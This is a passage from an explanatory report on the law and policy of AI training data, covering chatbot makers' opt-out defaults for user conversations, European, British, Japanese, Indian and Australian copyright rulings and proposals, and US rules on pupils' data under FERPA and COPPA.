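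The settlement also set no precedent, because the parties ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. It does not protect other companies that trained on the same LibGen files. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* tells class members that they can still join lawsuits against other developers, though those developers' lawyers can now use the price of about $3,000 a book in their own negotiations.

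## 2025: more chatbot makers train on users' conversations unless told not to

Users give their conversations to chatbot companies directly, on terms the companies wrote, whereas authors can sue over their books and website owners can block crawlers. In early 2025 Anthropic was the only one of six large American developers that still asked consumers before training on their chats. That autumn it joined the others in training on chats unless the user refuses. Microsoft has since moved in the opposite direction.

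### Why developers want conversations

Web pages show a model how people write for readers, and conversations add what people ask a chatbot for and whether the answer satisfied them. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) explains that its Copilot chatbot could learn from users' combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and could pick up colloquial phrases and local references. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) promises that future models will be better at coding and reasoning, and that safety systems will flag fewer harmless conversations.

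Developers are also short of new text. King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that developers admit they have already scraped as much English as they can from the web.

The companies disclose little about how they select conversations for training. Google describes human review in the most detail. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in 2026, reviewers, some from outside contractors, read a subset of chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before contractors see them. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

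Companies also try to remove identifying details. OpenAI (2025) built a model called Privacy Filter that masks names, phone numbers and similar details in training data, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. But masking a phone number is much easier than disguising a story that could identify someone. King and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions having HIV and, while asking for advice, reveals how they caught it. They also cite reporters who interviewed contractors reading chats for Meta. The contractors routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

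### The terms for personal accounts

The table compares the rules for consumers, taken mostly from the companies' latest notices. Anthropic's terms are those it announced in August 2025. Meta's retention period and all the entries on age except Microsoft's come from King and colleagues' reading of the policies in May 2025, so they may be out of date.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Users under 18 |
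|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Switch in privacy settings | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Not allowed |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Data controls, or OpenAI's privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Allowed from 13, with no separate training rule |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off | Training on teenagers' chats only if they opt in |
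| Meta AI | Yes | Objection form in the EU; no general opt-out in the US | As long as Meta needs them | Allowed from 13, with no separate training rule |
| Copilot (Microsoft), older app | Yes | Privacy settings | 18 months | No training on signed-in users' chats |
| Copilot, app released August 2026 | No | Not needed | In a history the user can delete | No training |

Microsoft's change came with a new version of the Copilot app on August 18, 2026. Microsoft states that it does not use prompts, responses or files from this version to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind the chatbot. The new version combines Copilot with the Microsoft 365 app, where Microsoft already had that rule, so the change may have resulted more from the merger than from a new view of consent. Microsoft may still use chats to choose advertisements. Users can stop it from using their past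 chats for this, but not their current conversation.

Opting out of training does not exclude every later conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that if a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. When a user sends Google feedback, it collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files. Both companies offer temporary chats that they do not train on.

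Americans who use Meta AI have fewer options. The AI ethics lecturer David Evan Harris told PolitiFact in 2025 that they have no standard legal right to opt out because no federal privacy law covers AI training. Social media users shared a form as Meta's opt-out, but it only lets people report answers that contain someone's personal information. Meta does promise to leave deleted chats out of future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

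Chatbot makers usually do not train on business customers' conversations by default. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education or healthcare workspaces unless the organisation chooses to share it, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its business, government and education plans. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy automatically. However, the default depends more on the type of contract than on payment, because subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans pay but still come under the consumer terms. Consumer terms also apply when an employee pastes a confidential report into a personal account, even if the employer has a business plan.

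### How Anthropic changed its terms

Anthropic previously trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. On August 28, 2025, it announced that everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up. Anthropic first gave existing users until September 28, as Loizos reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice* (2025), and later moved the deadline to October 8. After that, they had to make a selection to continue using Claude.

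According to TechYes, Anthropic's pop-up had a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. Below the button, in smaller print, was a switch that allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions. It was set to "On" by default, so users who clicked "Accept" without turning it off agreed to training.

If users allowed training, Anthropic would also keep their data for five years instead of 30 days, which it said would support model development and safety. The new terms covered only new and resumed chats. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that Anthropic may still process some content from people who opt out.

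During the Biden administration, the US Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies against quiet, retroactive changes to their terms. A company that collects data under one promise and later uses it under a looser one could be accused of treating customers unfairly or deceptively. When Anthropic made its change, AiNews wrote that nobody knew how actively the agency was still enforcing that warning. Anthropic's change was not quiet and mostly not retroactive, so critics have a stronger case when they object to the small print and the position of the switch.

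Microsoft's change to its terms comes closer to what the commission described. In what appears to be an earlier version of its Copilot FAQ, Microsoft promised not to train on uploaded files and said that opting out would exclude both past and future conversations. In the latest version for the older app, Microsoft includes uploaded files in its training data and limits the opt-out to future conversations. Whether the commission would object depends on how Microsoft told users about the change and whether it applied the new rule to files they had already uploaded.

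### What the Stanford researchers found in the policies

King and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links in it, and opened an account with each chatbot to see which notices new users receive. They sorted the documents' contents into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work.

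The researchers concluded that all six companies trained on consumers' chats by default, counting Anthropic's announced change, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. The main privacy policies often left out essential details. The researchers had to read six documents to work out what OpenAI did with chats.

The evidence is weaker for some companies than for others. Amazon's policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot that it might use conversations to improve its AI models. They also report that four companies appear to train on children's chats, but one of the four, Google, required teenagers to opt in. The researchers inferred that the other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, do so because they had no separate rule for teenagers.

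A privacy policy also shows only what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it actually does. King and colleagues did not survey users, so their study cannot show how many people know about the training setting or would choose to leave it on. They cite earlier research finding that people rarely read privacy policies and would need hundreds of hours to do so.

### Whether leaving a switch on is consent

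In Europe, the companies generally don't claim that a user's failure to opt out is consent. Google relies on legitimate interests when it uses text chats to develop its models, and asks for consent only for certain features, such as using audio and live recordings to improve its services. It leaves those recordings out by default, so it already has an opt-in for one kind of conversation. King and colleagues found that every company that mentioned the GDPR in its policies claimed legitimate interests as a basis for collecting data.

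A company that relied on consent would have trouble defending a training setting that is on by default, because the GDPR's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent. Consent must also be informed, specific, freely given and revocable. American law does not generally require such consent for chatbot training, but these tests are still a good way to judge how much a user has agreed to.

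Anthropic informed people fairly well, since every existing user had to see the pop-up to keep using Claude. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", and King and colleagues accuse the company of using guilt to persuade people to leave it on. The accusation is a little harsh, because the accompanying text plainly mentions training. But the label doesn't mention that OpenAI staff or contractors may read the conversation.

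Consent is specific when a person can agree to one use and refuse another. Google's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Gemini saves a user's chats and whether Google trains on them, so anyone who wants a saved history has to allow training. Turning the setting off also disables some connected apps, which makes the choice less free. Microsoft's older app let people refuse training and keep personalised answers. Claude's users could refuse training and keep using the service, but Meta AI users in the United States have no comparable choice.

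Letting users withdraw consent is the hardest requirement for developers to meet. Users can turn training off at any time, but that does not remove what a finished model has already learned. Deleted chats can also survive. OpenAI normally erases them within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated them from the user's account.

Developers reply that they tell users about training and let them refuse. OpenAI says users control whether it uses their chats to improve its models, and Anthropic says much the same. This is a better defence than any company has for web scraping, where the people whose data is collected usually get no notice. A person who reads the setting and leaves it on has arguably agreed.

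A default applies even to people who never look at it. In Lawenda's survey of Central European websites, most sites kept a refusal that their hosting or shop company had turned on, and hardly any owners turned one on themselves. Chat users may behave differently, but a low opt-out rate would not prove that they had agreed to training.

Inertia would hurt developers under an opt-in rule too, because many people who don't mind training would never bother to turn it on. King and colleagues still recommend that lawmakers require opt-in. Anthropic was already interrupting every user with a pop-up, so it could have avoided the effect of inertia in either direction by showing equally prominent yes and no buttons, with neither selected in advance.

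### People who never saw the switch

Even a perfectly designed consent process lets only the user decide whether a conversation is used for training. Suppose the man in Cork had asked a chatbot about his sister's hospital treatment instead of posting a comment. He might include her symptoms, her medication and their family history, and he would decide whether all of it could be used for training. In its notice, Google asks users to respect other people's rights and to upload only content they have rights to, which leaves the user responsible for protecting the sister.

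In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta promises not to train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. In March 2026, it added a clarification that it may train on messages shared this way. One member of a group chat can therefore supply everyone's messages, even if another member would have refused. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy also lets the company record what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

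An opt-in rule would not help the sister either, because the company would ask her brother for consent. King and colleagues also recommend that developers filter personal information out of all chats by default, including uploaded files. That would protect her better, but a filter that removes her name might still leave details that could identify her, such as being the only patient on a small ward with a rare disease.

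## Late 2025 and 2026: courts and governments outside the United States reach different answers

EU copyright law allows a company to mine a work for text and data unless the owner objects. European judges therefore ask whether training a model counts as text and data mining under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive and, if it does, whether the developer had lawful access to the work and whether the owner had validly reserved the right to mine it. They do not weigh the four fair use factors that US courts apply. As Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, explains, training, the finished model and the model's output raise separate issues, so a developer can win on one and lose on another.

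### A photograph in LAION's dataset

The first German case was about preparing data before training. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit, built the LAION-5B dataset of links to nearly six billion images with their captions. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check with software whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading, and Kneschke sued.

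In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the exception for scientific research, which copyright owners cannot opt out of. The judges held that comparing a picture with its caption is a form of analysis, and that building a free dataset counts as research even if companies later use it for commercial products. The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that LAION could also rely on the general mining exception, and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

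The law firm Hannes Snellman stresses that the appeal judges expressly limited their reasoning to the steps before training. The case also gives commercial developers less than it seems to, because LAION distributes only links and captions. A company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own exception to do so.

### Song lyrics inside ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the finished model and its answers. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Users who simply asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics received large parts of them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models hold no copies of particular songs, only what they have learned from the training data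 as a whole, and that users were responsible for the answers to their prompts.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. As the law professor Förster (2026) explains, the court held that the mining exception covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but not the lyrics memorised in the model, which it treated as reproductions in their own right. It also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, which were further reproductions. The judges reasoned that lawmakers had allowed mining because extracting information from a work does not interfere with the owner's ability to sell it, whereas a model that stores the lyrics does.

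Lawyers disagree about the scope of the ruling. In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, Meese (2025) writes that the exception did not apply to training itself, which would make nearly all commercial training in Germany unlawful without a licence. Förster limits the infringement to memorised works. The narrower reading fits the evidence better, since the judges considered only lyrics that ChatGPT could recite. If it is correct, the ruling helps the writers of famous texts far more than everyone else. A hit song appears on hundreds of lyrics sites and is short enough to memorise whole, whereas Llama memorised hardly any of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

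The court largely granted GEMA's demands for an injunction, information and damages, but it dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The court could have asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the exception but saw no need, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

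GEMA won again in July 2026, when the same Munich court barred the music generator Suno from copying certain songs or training on them without consent, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying them directly but admitted that it had used "Forever Young" during development. That ruling was not final either, and OpenAI's appeal was still pending. GEMA wants AI developers to pay for using songs rather than to be banned from using them. It is seeking fees for training, for reproducing songs in the output and for what users then do with the output, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

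### Why a London judge found no copy

A week before the first Munich ruling, a London judge found that a different model contained no copies of its training images. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the London company that trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures listed in LAION's dataset. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had done the training in Britain. It also dropped its claim about generated images because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

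That left a claim about importing. Under British law, a company infringes copyright if it knowingly imports or distributes an "infringing copy" of a work. The term includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, because anyone who made it in Britain would have had to copy Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, like a model, can be an "article". But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one. (Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of the model sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark.)

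| | *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Evidence about the model | Simple prompts produced the lyrics almost word for word | Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs |
| Legal question | Had OpenAI reproduced the lyrics in any form? | Was the model an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain? |
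| Did the model contain copies? | Yes | No |
| Appeal | OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court | The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the evidence. GEMA showed that anyone could get the lyrics out of ChatGPT, while Getty accepted that its photographs were not in the weights and argued that this made no difference. Some of the disagreement also comes from the statutes. The EU's 2001 copyright directive, which German law follows, covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Under that wording, it hardly matters that the lyrics are spread across billions of numbers. Getty had to rely on rules that Parliament wrote with pirated goods in mind, which applied only to an article that was itself a copy.

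The rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to, because only the Munich court had proof that a model could recite a song. Without that proof, the court would have had little reason to find a copy in the model, and a London judge who had it might well have found one.

### A story about dolphins reaches the EU's highest court

The EU Court of Justice has the final word on the directive's meaning, and its first case on generative AI involves Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Somebody later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article.

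Like Company accused Google of training on its articles and of reproducing them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on a separate right that the directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Budapest court put four questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, two about training and two about answers. The Court of Justice's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot's text as "partially identical" to the publisher's website. That overstates the overlap, because the summary Gemini gave included an invented pool.

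Judges questioned both sides for six hours, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). One asked Google whether it accepted that models might memorise text. Google's lawyer said that memorisation could not be completely ruled out in a statistical system but that nothing showed Gemini had reproduced these articles, Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News.

On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general, advised the court not to answer the questions about training, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Advocates general are independent advisers, and the judges often follow their opinions but do not have to. He said there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case. He nevertheless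 gave his view that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works.

To reach that view, Szpunar had to address the three-step test, an international rule that also limits EU copyright exceptions. Such an exception may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably harm the work's owner. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that training is compatible with all three conditions. But Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

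The opinion limits the exception, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*, an article for the German site KIberblick. Developers may not collect text from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries or bypass technical barriers, and they must respect valid reservations of rights. On this view, the exception would not cover the LibGen downloads that Judge Chhabria excused in Meta's case, however transformative the training was.

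Publishers did better on the answers that chatbots like Gemini write from pages they look up live, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar would find that a chatbot infringes the publisher's right if it reached the article unlawfully, such as by evading a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses the article's wording or manner of expression to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the company that runs the chatbot responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

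A chatbot could still repeat the facts in an article open to everyone. Rijo notes that Like Company's own example probably fails Szpunar's test. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) focused on the risk to Gemini's answers, but Google got most of what it wanted on training.

If the judges follow Szpunar's advice, they will not settle the question of training for the EU, and the Munich appeal court will have his reasoning to consider but no binding answer. His general rule is consistent with the narrower reading of the first Munich ruling, because training can usually be lawful data mining even if storing particular lyrics is not.

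### When a refusal counts

Google had argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open to crawlers has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejected this, partly because a publisher that blocks Google's crawlers may lose its place in search results, so not blocking them is poor evidence of consent.

Under the mining exception, though, a developer may use a work unless its owner has objected in the right form. For online material, the directive asks for something like "machine-readable means". Robots.txt files are plainly machine-readable. Website owners write terms of use for people, but Longpre and colleagues found that those terms restrict far more text than robots.txt files do. If ordinary terms of use count as valid objections, developers who obey only robots.txt are ignoring most objections.

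The first Hamburg court suggested, without needing to decide, that the stock agency's terms could be machine-readable because modern software can interpret ordinary sentences. But the appeal judges held that Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably act on such terms in 2021, when LAION made its copy. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar takes a similar view. He accepts robots.txt, including refusals of Google-Extended, and thinks terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

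Under this approach, the same refusal in a website's terms might have had no effect in 2021 but be binding in 2026, now that chatbots can summarise a contract. That is fair to developers, who could not obey a notice their software was unable to read, but harder on owners who objected early and clearly and cannot get their work out of models trained before the software improved. It would be odd for a company to sell a model that explains legal documents while claiming that its crawler cannot detect a ban on scraping. The company might reply that running a language model over the terms of millions of sites is expensive, but it would not need to reread them for every page.

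Even a robots.txt file can fail to reserve a publisher's rights. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against the newspaper publisher DPG Media and others in a dispute with a news-monitoring service. The publishers had refused several AI crawlers by name, and the court held that this did not reserve their rights against a company whose crawler was not listed. The Cork newspaper's file, which names only GPTBot and CCBot, would have the same weakness.

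A shared robots.txt signal against AI training would help, and Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour one, though it does not cover pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question. It also works only on sites the copyright owner controls.

Szpunar believes publishers have a strong bargaining position because they can block crawlers and sue over recognisable answers. Schrepel (2026), a competition scholar, disagrees in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, because a publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can answer from another publisher's article. He counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that contain assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a cited source. He grants that several of these assumptions are standard. His objection on bargaining power is convincing, however, because Szpunar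 acknowledged the risk to search traffic when he rejected implied consent.

### Britain proposes an opt-out and retreats

British law restricts training more than EU law does, but it is less strict about what training produces. Since 2014 it has let people with lawful access to a work mine it for non-commercial research, but it has no such exception for commercial developers. In December 2024 the government proposed adding one. Its preferred option, which resembled the EU's rule, would have let anyone train on works they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved the right, and would have required developers to disclose more about their training data.

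In February 2025 more than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, protested by releasing an album of recordings of empty studios. They used the track titles to spell out a sentence telling the government not to legalise music theft for the benefit of AI companies. National newspapers ran a joint campaign on their front pages. The creators' main complaint was that they would have to find out about each use of their work and object to it in the right form, even though the work was on sites they did not run.

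The government received more than 11,500 responses. Those who used its online survey chose among four options:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

These figures show that the people who would have had to use the opt-out did not want it. They do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and creators' organisations urged their members to do so. The large developers were not enthusiastic about the opt-out either, and OpenAI and Google both argued for something closer to a broad exception.

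The dispute moved to Parliament, where the film director Beeban Kidron led the House of Lords in repeatedly amending a data bill to make developers reveal which works they had used. The government defeated those amendments in the House of Commons but accepted a duty, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects within nine months. It published both in March 2026. By then it had abandoned the opt-out as its preferred option, and it said it would gather more evidence before changing the law. Commercial developers in Britain therefore still had no copyright exception for training, and under the Getty ruling British authors still could not object when a company trained a model abroad and sold it in Britain.

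### Japan, India and Australia

Japan's Article 30-4 lets anyone copy works for data analysis, unless the copying is for the enjoyment of a work or unreasonably harms the owner. The Agency for Cultural Affairs explained these limits in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024), which does not bind the courts. A developer that further trains a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it will reproduce her creative expression needs permission, because part of the purpose is enjoyment. Copying a database that its owner sells for analysis would cause unreasonable harm. The agency also warned that a developer that knowingly collects works from pirate sites is more likely to be responsible for infringements by the resulting model.

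Ordinary authors still have no general right to refuse to let their work be used for training. Japanese newspapers have objected more to chatbots' answers than to training. In August 2025 three of the largest, *Yomiuri*, *Asahi* and *Nikkei*, sued the AI search service Perplexity for copying their articles to answer users' questions.

India may take nearly the opposite approach to payment. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a compulsory licence, under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and owners could not refuse. Once their AI products earned money, developers would pay a share of the revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a central non-profit body would collect the money and distribute it to rights holders. Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented and asked for a mining exception with an opt-out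 instead.

Such a licence would spare developers the cost of finding and bargaining with millions of owners, and it would pay authors whom nobody would approach for an individual licence. According to Schrepel, Szpunar also thought a fixed tariff might be preferable where individual deals cost too much. But the payments could be tiny. Suppose a company earned $2 billion and owed 1% of it. If the collecting body divided the $20 million equally among 20 million works, each would earn a dollar. The licence would also prevent authors who object to AI on principle from refusing the use of their work.

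Australia has neither a general fair use doctrine nor a mining exception. Its Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the idea of an exception in August 2025, and the government ruled it out in October. The government asked a group of experts to consider paid collective licensing, among other things. Opposition to an Australian AI copyright proposal was growing in November 2026, according to Harfield (2026) in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, published by the Copyright Alliance.

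| Place | Who may train without asking the owner? | Who gets paid? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, on Szpunar's reading | Anyone with lawful access, if the owner has made no valid reservation | Owners who reserve their rights and then sell a licence | Any owner, except against scientific research bodies |
| Britain | Non-commercial researchers with lawful access | Owners who license commercial training | Owners, but only for copying done in Britain |
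| Japan | Anyone whose purpose is not enjoyment of the work, unless the copying unreasonably harms the owner | Owners who sell data for analysis | Few owners |
| India (proposal) | Any developer with lawful access | All owners who claim their share of the royalties | Nobody |
| Australia | Nobody under a specific exception for training | Owners who license training | Owners, but only for copying done in Australia |

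### Whether strict rules move training abroad

Opponents of strict rules often say that requiring licences will drive a country's AI industry away without protecting anyone, because developers will train somewhere else. In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that countries with restrictive data-mining laws lose the chance to build models suited to their own languages and cultures. Biga wrote the brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank, with funding from Meta. Biga still considers the EU's opt-out a balanced compromise and points out that copyright applies to what a model produces, even where training requires no licence.

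Getty's case supports part of the argument. Stability, a London company, trained its model on servers abroad, so Getty could not sue in London over the training, and the finished model was legal to import. British law restricted training in Britain but gave Getty no control over a model that its photographs had helped to create. But nothing in the case shows that Stability chose foreign servers because of copyright. A developer might train in the United States simply because American cloud companies have plenty of computing power to rent.

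Comparing countries does not reveal much of an effect either. Japan has had one of the most permissive laws since 2019, yet the leading chatbots come from the United States and China. American developers have stayed in the United States even though a single class action there cost one of them $1.5 billion. In Australia, technology executives had promised that a mining exception would bring billions of dollars of foreign investment. Less than two months after the government refused to create one, OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement with the Australian company NextDC to develop a data centre worth about A$7 billion in Sydney. This is weak evidence about training, because a data centre can be used to answer users' questions without training any models. But it suggests that electricity, land and customers matter to investors at least as much as copyright.

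The argument also depends on what the law regulates. A ban on copying applies where the servers are, and a developer can avoid it by using servers elsewhere. The Munich court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and OpenAI could comply with that part by running its models from another country. It would have much more trouble escaping liability for lyrics that it shows to people in Germany. Szpunar's test for chatbot answers would likewise protect European publishers wherever the company had trained its model. India's proposal goes further by charging a share of revenue, so a developer that moved its training to Singapore would still owe royalties if it sold the chatbot in India. (The EU's AI Act tries to close the gap in another way, by asking companies that sell general-purpose models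 in Europe to respect reservations even when they train elsewhere.)

Strict rules could harm local developers in a different way. Copyright scholars warn in the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash judgment might push Europe into an economy of licences in which multinationals from outside Europe sell AI as a service, while creators are still not asked for consent or given a fair share of the revenue. Unlike large companies, a university cannot afford to license whole archives. An opt-out seems much less of a burden, since the Swiss team behind Apertus honoured websites' refusals and still built a good model. Requiring a licence for every work would leave such a project with little besides old books, government documents and openly licensed pages, unless someone else paid for the rest.

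## 2025 and 2026: schools and regulators restrict training on pupils' data

Unlike an adult who dislikes a chatbot's terms, a pupil whose teacher sets homework on one may not be able to turn training off or stop using it, because the school chose the product and accepted the terms. The pupils who sued Turnitin's owner would have received a zero if they had refused its terms, but the trial judge still held them to the contract.

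Several parties have a say over the same piece of schoolwork. The pupil normally owns the copyright in her essay, her parents exercise many of her legal rights until she is 18, and the school decides which companies receive her records. A company that has the school's permission may still need the family's.

Education Week (2026) reported that teachers often cannot tell whether a school's AI tool will use their lesson plans or their pupils' data to train the next model. Most American rules on pupils' data were written to address school records and advertising. In 2025 and 2026, authorities in the United States and England, and an academy for teachers, addressed AI training directly.

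### What American schools may share

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, requires schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, including public schools, to get a parent's written consent before they release a pupil's education records. The right to consent passes to the pupil when she turns 18 or goes to college.

An education record is material that directly concerns a pupil and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) describes a 2002 Supreme Court case about pupils who marked each other's papers. The court held that those marks were not education records before the teacher recorded them. Work that a pupil submits through an online platform is usually an education record, according to Student Privacy Compass' *The EdTech Service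 Provider's Guide to Student Privacy* (2025).

Schools rarely ask parents for consent to each piece of software. They rely instead on an exception for "school officials", which the Education Department's guidance extends to software companies on four conditions:

1. The company does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own staff.
2. It has a legitimate educational interest in the records, by criteria the school has announced to parents.
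3. The school has direct control over how the company uses and keeps the records.
4. The company uses the records only for the authorised purpose and does not pass them on without permission.

The last condition matters most for training. The regulation (*What limitations apply to the redisclosure of information?*, eCFR) allows recipients to use the information "only for the purposes for which the disclosure was made". If a school shares essays so that a chatbot can give feedback on them, the company cannot use those identifiable essays to train a general model for sale to banks. The third condition also weighs against such training, because a school has little control over an essay once a model has been trained on it.

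It is harder to judge whether a company may use pupils' data to improve the tool it supplies to their school. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) said that a company supplying email and document software could use identifiable data to improve its delivery of those applications, such as by filtering spam. A company might argue that training a tutoring model on pupils' questions is the same kind of improvement, but the better model would serve every customer, whereas a spam filter serves the school that supplied the data. Student Privacy Compass warns companies that a contract does not qualify for the exception if it allows them to use data "to improve our services" without limiting this to educational purposes.

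FERPA also stops applying once a company has de-identified the records. The company must remove identifying details and reasonably conclude that nobody could work out who the pupil is, even using other available information. The U.S. Department of Education allows a company to develop new products from de-identified data about how pupils use a service, such as how long they spend on a task, unless the company's contract forbids it. Data of this kind is fairly easy to de-identify, but a pupil's essay about her parents' divorce may identify her to people in her town even without her name.

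Parents cannot sue under FERPA. The Education Department can withhold a school's federal funding, but that would also hurt the pupils. In a law journal article, Clarke (2026) proposes that Congress hold companies that act as school officials to the same duties as the school and forbid them to train commercial AI models on pupils' data.

Some states already regulate companies directly. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) bars online services for schools from using pupils' data for commercial purposes. More than 20 states have adopted similar laws, according to Student Privacy Compass. California does let companies use de-identified data to improve educational products, so its law only partly fills the gap that FERPA leaves.

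### Parental consent under COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds companies directly, but it protects only children under 13. It covers online services aimed at children and services whose operators know they are collecting a child's personal information. Operators must notify parents and obtain consent by a method likely to reach an actual parent, such as checking a payment card.

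The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, amended its rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rules require companies to let parents consent to the collection and use of a child's information without also consenting to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that disclosing a child's information to train or develop AI is never integral.

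That protection is limited because the separate consent covers only disclosure to another company. A reading app needs it to send children's stories to an AI developer for training. A developer that runs its own chatbot for children and trains its own model on their chats discloses nothing to a third party, so it can ask for consent to the training along with consent to everything else. It must still tell parents about the training and obtain their consent.

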